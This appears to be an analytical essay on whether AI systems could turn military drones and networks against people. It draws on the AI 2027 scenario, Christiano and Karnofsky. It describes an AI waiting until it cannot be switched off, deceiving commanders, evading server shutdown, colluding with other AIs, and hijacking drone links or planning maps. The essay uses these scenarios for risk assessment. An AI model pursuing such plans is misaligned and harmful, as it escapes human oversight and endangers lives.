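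*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario written to be predictively accurate, is the most detailed account. In the darker of its two endings, an AI system called Agent-5 could attempt an open coup in December 2027, but it waits because people could probably still "pull the plug" and have more physical force, including nuclear weapons. In 2028 it persuades the American military that China is building terrifying weapons, while Chinese AI systems make the same argument in Beijing. American commanders overcome their discomfort and take humans out of the loop. By the end of that year, new factories are making a million robots a month.

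Ukraine's output in 2025 and Russia's reported plan for 2026 together come to about 980,000 FPV drones a month, close to the scenario's million machines a month. But people assemble, arm and launch the FPV drones, whereas the robots in the scenario increasingly build and maintain one another.

Drones also have only a minor part in the scenario's final attack. In 2030 the AI system that succeeds Agent-5 kills most people with biological weapons, and drones hunt down the few survivors. If people would lose this way, machines' access to laboratories matters much more than the share of armed force they control beforehand.

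### Five premises

The version of the argument that does depend on armed forces needs five things to be true:

1. AI systems control a decisive part of armed force.
2. They can form an aim of their own and pursue it.
3. They turn against people at about the same time.
4. People cannot disarm them, switch them off, or stop refuelling and repairing them in time.
5. The force that people still control loses.

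If one premise is true, the others become more likely, because an AI system that could plan a revolt would also be better at choosing the moment and at hiding from anyone who could switch it off. Multiplying the premises' probabilities as if they were independent would therefore understate the chance that all of them are true. For five premises at 60 percent each, it would give about 8 percent.

*War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) gives a reason to doubt that armies will hand over a decisive part of their force to AI at all. Commercial AI benefits from stable institutions, which may be missing in war, and the complexity and uncertainty of conflict tend to hinder ambitious automation. The war in Ukraine partly supports this, since software has improved most at narrow tasks such as navigation and terminal guidance, and less at distinguishing an army truck from a farmer's.

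Armies have still adopted unreliable software. Terminal guidance spread while manufacturers were still complaining about it, because a drone that loses its radio link usually does better with flawed guidance than with none. *AI 2027* relies on a similar pressure, in which each side automates out of fear of the other. That part of the scenario is believable, but its speed is much less certain because its commanders act on advice from a superintelligent system, and no such system exists.

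### Software without aims

An image classifier cannot defect, because it has no plan that continues from one picture to the next and no model of the war, the officer who launched it or the possibility of being switched off. Christiano's reason for expecting influence-seeking systems applies to software that understands the world well enough to see that good performance will bring it more power, and a network that sorts trucks from tanks is far from that level of understanding.

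On paper, the Nvidia computer in the Russian MS001 drone can perform 67 trillion operations a second, about two-thirds of the 100 trillion Karnofsky assumes for a human-level AI system. The recognition software described earlier needs only about 0.9 trillion, or roughly 1 percent of his figure. The comparison overstates the drone's capability, because the manufacturer's figure counts simpler operations and a large AI model would also need far more memory. Karnofsky's assumption is also low, about a tenth of the central estimate in the report he used. Still, the software on a drone could change faster than its hardware suggests.

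Many classifiers can fail together without any of them having an aim. Suppose an army has trained one network on summer pictures and installed it in 10,000 drones. After the first snow, all of them may start to mistake farm buildings for vehicles. People could die from this correlated failure, but the drones wouldn't hide it from investigators or change tactics when they responded, and it would end once crews stopped launching the drones.

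In Christiano's story, ordinary failures of this kind can start the disaster, but it becomes permanent only because capable influence-seeking systems exploit it. Today's drones could contribute to the initial failures, but the aim of gaining influence would have to come from a larger system, such as the language models that some armed forces now use in planning. A planning system with its own aims wouldn't need drones that shared them, because a drone will fly to whatever coordinates it receives.

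A person could also supply the aim. In the other ending of *AI 2027*, some of the people in charge fantasise about secretly instructing AI systems to obey them while appearing to serve everyone. They hold back partly because allies might betray them and partly because engineers have made the systems' reasoning easier to read. A hidden instruction doesn't require an intelligent machine, since a programmer could write guidance software that steers towards or away from vehicles with a certain marking. Davidson and his co-authors' argument is therefore closer to present technology than the others, though its largest version still needs robots that can replace soldiers.

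### Many suppliers, shared parts

A revolt by one manufacturer's drones would be a serious accident, but the rest of the army could deal with it. The danger is much greater if most of the force fails together. Similarly, Dung and Mai (2025) argue that combining several AI safety methods can work even if some of them fail, but that how much it helps depends on how correlated their failures are.

The same reasoning applies to suppliers. Suppose that six companies each supply a sixth of an army's guidance software, and that each has a 10 percent chance of a dangerous flaw in a given year. If the flaws are independent, the chance that at least four companies have a flaw in the same year is about 0.13 percent. Now suppose that half of each company's risk comes from a component they all use. Each company is as safe as before, but the chance that at least four have a flaw in the same year is about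 5 percent, nearly 40 times as high.

Armed forces in the war have both variety and common parts:

| What drones may share | Variety | Common part |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance software | Ukrainian units can choose from 46 AI products | One company's software runs on an order of 50,000 Shrikes |
| Computer | Investigators found a Raspberry Pi in a Geran-5 | Several Russian types carry an Nvidia Jetson Orin |
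| Training images | Companies train their own networks | More than 100 companies use one Ukrainian data platform |
| Battlefield software | An FPV crew can fly without it | DELTA serves units across Ukraine's forces |

Some of these common parts are more dangerous than others. A faulty chip would most likely make drones crash. Shared training images could lead different companies' software to make the same mistakes, such as failing to detect a new kind of camouflage. Shared code could do more harm, because whoever changes it can change what the drones attack, and an update can spread the change to every drone that accepts it.

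Armies use up expendable drones quickly. If Ukraine keeps about two weeks' supply, a bad update that reached every factory on the same day would be in most newly launched drones two weeks later. If the drones misbehaved as soon as they were launched, the first few would alert the army. If the update had no effect until a set date, the army would get no such warning, but most of the drones would be in boxes without power on that date.

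AI systems could also agree to defect together. In the milder ending of *AI 2027*, the company cuts the shared memory between copies of a system it suspects. The copies can still settle on the simplest lie, but they contradict each other on the details. This fictional example suggests that limiting how freely military AI systems can communicate with one another would be a sensible precaution.

A commenter under Christiano's post doubted that powerful AI systems would defect together. The commenter argued that those with the most influence also have the most to lose in a catastrophe, so they have a reason to police each other. Every world leader could in theory launch a coup on the same day, but this is very unlikely without a way to coordinate. Another commenter replied by citing China's warlord era, when many military commanders took power for themselves without much coordination. This example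 shows that a common cause can be enough to make many commanders defect, although they ended up fighting each other, so nobody gained a united army.

Rivalry between countries makes a joint revolt even harder. Russian and Ukrainian drones use different software and networks, and would presumably keep attacking the other side. *AI 2027* avoids this problem by having the American and Chinese systems make a secret deal. Shulman imagined an outcome in which AI systems take over the United States and China, including their robot armies, while Japan's robot armies remain under human control.

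### Arming the next drone

An FPV drone could attack its own side only once. Its battery would run out within about an hour anyway, and someone has to fit the next drone's charge, connect its battery and put it in position. A crew also has to reload a heavy bomber after each attack. Even a Geran-5 can fly for only about two hours.

On average, about 300 Ukrainian strike drones are in the air at any moment. If all of them attacked Ukrainian troops and hit as often as usual, they would make about 130 hits, less than 2 percent of what Ukraine's drones hit on an average day in October. The attack would be terrible for the soldiers below, but it would not defeat the army, because its crews could refuse to launch more drones.

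The protection is weaker for machines that stay in service longer. An uncrewed combat aircraft can return to a base, and an armed ground robot can hold a position for weeks. Both still need people to refuel, rearm and repair them. In *AI 2027*, robot factories remove this dependence, and Agent-5 waits until they exist. This implies that a revolt would probably fail while people do the physical work.

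People are an obstacle to a revolt only if they know something is wrong. An AI system that wrote the orders or filled in the target list could have crews arm thousands of drones for what looked like an ordinary offensive. The six to nine people behind a single FPV strike would all do their jobs, each assuming that somebody else had checked the target. Crew size is therefore a much better guide to who could stop a revolt after noticing it than to who would notice it.

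Switching off the AI itself raises the same problem. Karnofsky accepts that people could hinder a hostile AI by shutting down servers, but he thinks a large population of AI systems would find a way round this, for example by having human allies rent other servers or by making its activity look like normal work. He offers these as illustrations, and their success would depend on how capable the systems are. Military networks have an advantage over commercial ones here because their operators already expect enemies to break in.

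### Control through the network

An AI system could misuse a weapon even if the weapon isn't autonomous. For example, operators fly Ukraine's Zozulia attack drones through satellite internet. An AI system that broke into that connection could send its own commands, and the drone could not distinguish them from the pilot's unless the pilot's commands carried a secret code that the intruder lacked. This attack would not work on a Molniya drone without a radio, because it can't receive commands.

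Onboard autonomy may therefore be a poor measure of how easily an AI system could take over a weapon. A Zozulia whose pilot picks every target isn't autonomous by the Pentagon's definition, but a capable intruder could redirect it in mid-flight. A drone that hunts for trucks by itself does count as an autonomous weapon, but an AI system couldn't redirect it after takeoff.

The exposure depends on the kind of link, and on how early the intruder gets in:

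| Weapon | Could an intruder redirect it in flight? | Could false data or altered code misdirect it before launch? |
|---|---|---|
| FPV drone with a radio link | Yes, by taking over the link or the pilot's controls | Yes, if the crew trusts a false target or installs the code |
| FPV drone on an optical fibre | Only through the pilot's controls | Yes, in the same ways |
| Drone flown over satellite internet | Yes, from anywhere on the connection | Yes |
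| Long-range drone with no data link | Only by falsifying satellite signals, if it uses them | Yes, by changing the coordinates |
| Drone that searches for targets with no radio link | Only by falsifying satellite signals, if it uses them | Yes, by changing the search area or the classes it attacks |

None of the entries in the last column is "no". Removing the radio protects a drone in flight, but someone still has to load its map, target and software beforehand, often from a computer connected to others. An AI system with access to that computer could misdirect the drone, however autonomous it is.

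Giving troops false information may require the least access. If the battlefield map showed a Ukrainian trench as Russian, a fire support officer might send an FPV team to attack it. The pilot would see the trench on camera, but even from 50 metres a soldier may be only a few pixels wide, too few to make out a uniform. The crew would probably attack if they trusted the map. After a few strikes, though, the units under attack would call their headquarters, and commanders would stop believing the map. The method would perhaps work for hours rather than weeks.

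Jammers around Kyiv already use false satellite signals to send Russian drones off course, without AI and without touching the drones' software. Taking control of thousands of weapons would be much harder, because an attacker would have to break into several systems built to resist a hostile state and stay hidden until the attack. Karnofsky answers that AI systems might vastly outnumber the people who work on cybersecurity. That is possible in his scenario, but defenders would have AI systems too, and his argument requires many of those to change sides as well.

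Unlike onboard autonomy, control through a network fails if people cut the network. The jammers that already stop many piloted drones would also work against drones that a hostile AI was steering by radio. Ukraine could disconnect DELTA and let FPV teams near the front receive their targets by voice. But it would lose much of its long-range attack capability while still facing its enemy, so a commander might hesitate for too long. The more an army depends on its network, the more capability it loses by disconnecting. Christiano made a similar point about society as a whole, warning that an effort to rely less on brittle machines might be very expensive.

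A hostile AI would thus have to choose between steering weapons through a connection and putting their instructions on board. With a connection, it could change the weapons' targets, but people could jam or cut the link. Jamming would not stop drones that carried their instructions on board, but the AI would have to decide beforehand what each one would do and could not react when people did something unexpected. A swarm that planned for itself and communicated within the group would partly avoid this problem, though the largest swarm missions reported from Ukraine involve eight drones.

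A better measure of exposure would therefore be the share of weapons that accept commands, targets or code through a system shared with many other weapons. No armed force publishes that share. It is probably much higher than the share of weapons that choose their own targets, because digital maps and planning software spread through armies long before such weapons did. The 3 million strike missions recorded in Mission Control don't measure it, because a program can record a mission without being able to steer the drone.

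### How small a part might be enough

A hostile AI might not need to control much of a country's armed forces if it controlled the right part. Coup organisers don't usually command most of the army either. A few hundred weapons could kill a country's leaders, destroy its communications or hold the sites where it keeps its most dangerous weapons.

They usually need the rest of the army to stay in its barracks, though. A simple model of combat, Lanchester's square law, shows how much this matters. It assumes that everyone on each side can fire at the other, so that a side's strength grows with the square of its numbers. If 1 percent of a force fights the other 99 percent, each of its weapons has to be 99² = 9,801 times as effective to make the fight even:

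| Share of the force that defects | Share that people can still use | How many times as effective each defecting weapon must be |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 9,801 |
| 1% | 10% | 100 |
| 1% | 2% | 4 |
| 10% | 90% | 81 |
| 10% | 20% | 4 |

In the model, a defecting 1 percent gains far more from paralysing the others than from slightly better weapons, though real battles are messier and surprise can matter a great deal. In the third row, 97 percent of the force does nothing. An AI system would have to bring that about through false orders, broken communications or confusion about who the enemy is, which again requires control of networks more than of drones.

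The paralysis would also have to last. Drones run out of power in an hour or two, while soldiers who have lost their radios still have rifles and can usually find their commander by evening. In a human coup, other units often give way because they expect the plotters to win or don't object strongly to that outcome. They might accept a general as leader more readily than a machine, although a machine could present a general on television as the leader.

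A small force can also win by finding allies. In *AI 2027*, American defence officials worry less about what an escaped AI could do alone than about what it could do with a foreign adversary. *AI 2027* compares this with Hernán Cortés, who fled the Aztec capital Tenochtitlan, allied with rival city-states and later destroyed the city with a mostly native army. Karnofsky likewise expects AI systems to recruit people, or to strike a deal with a government for protection. Such allies would bring their own soldiers and weapons, which a count of autonomous drones would not include.
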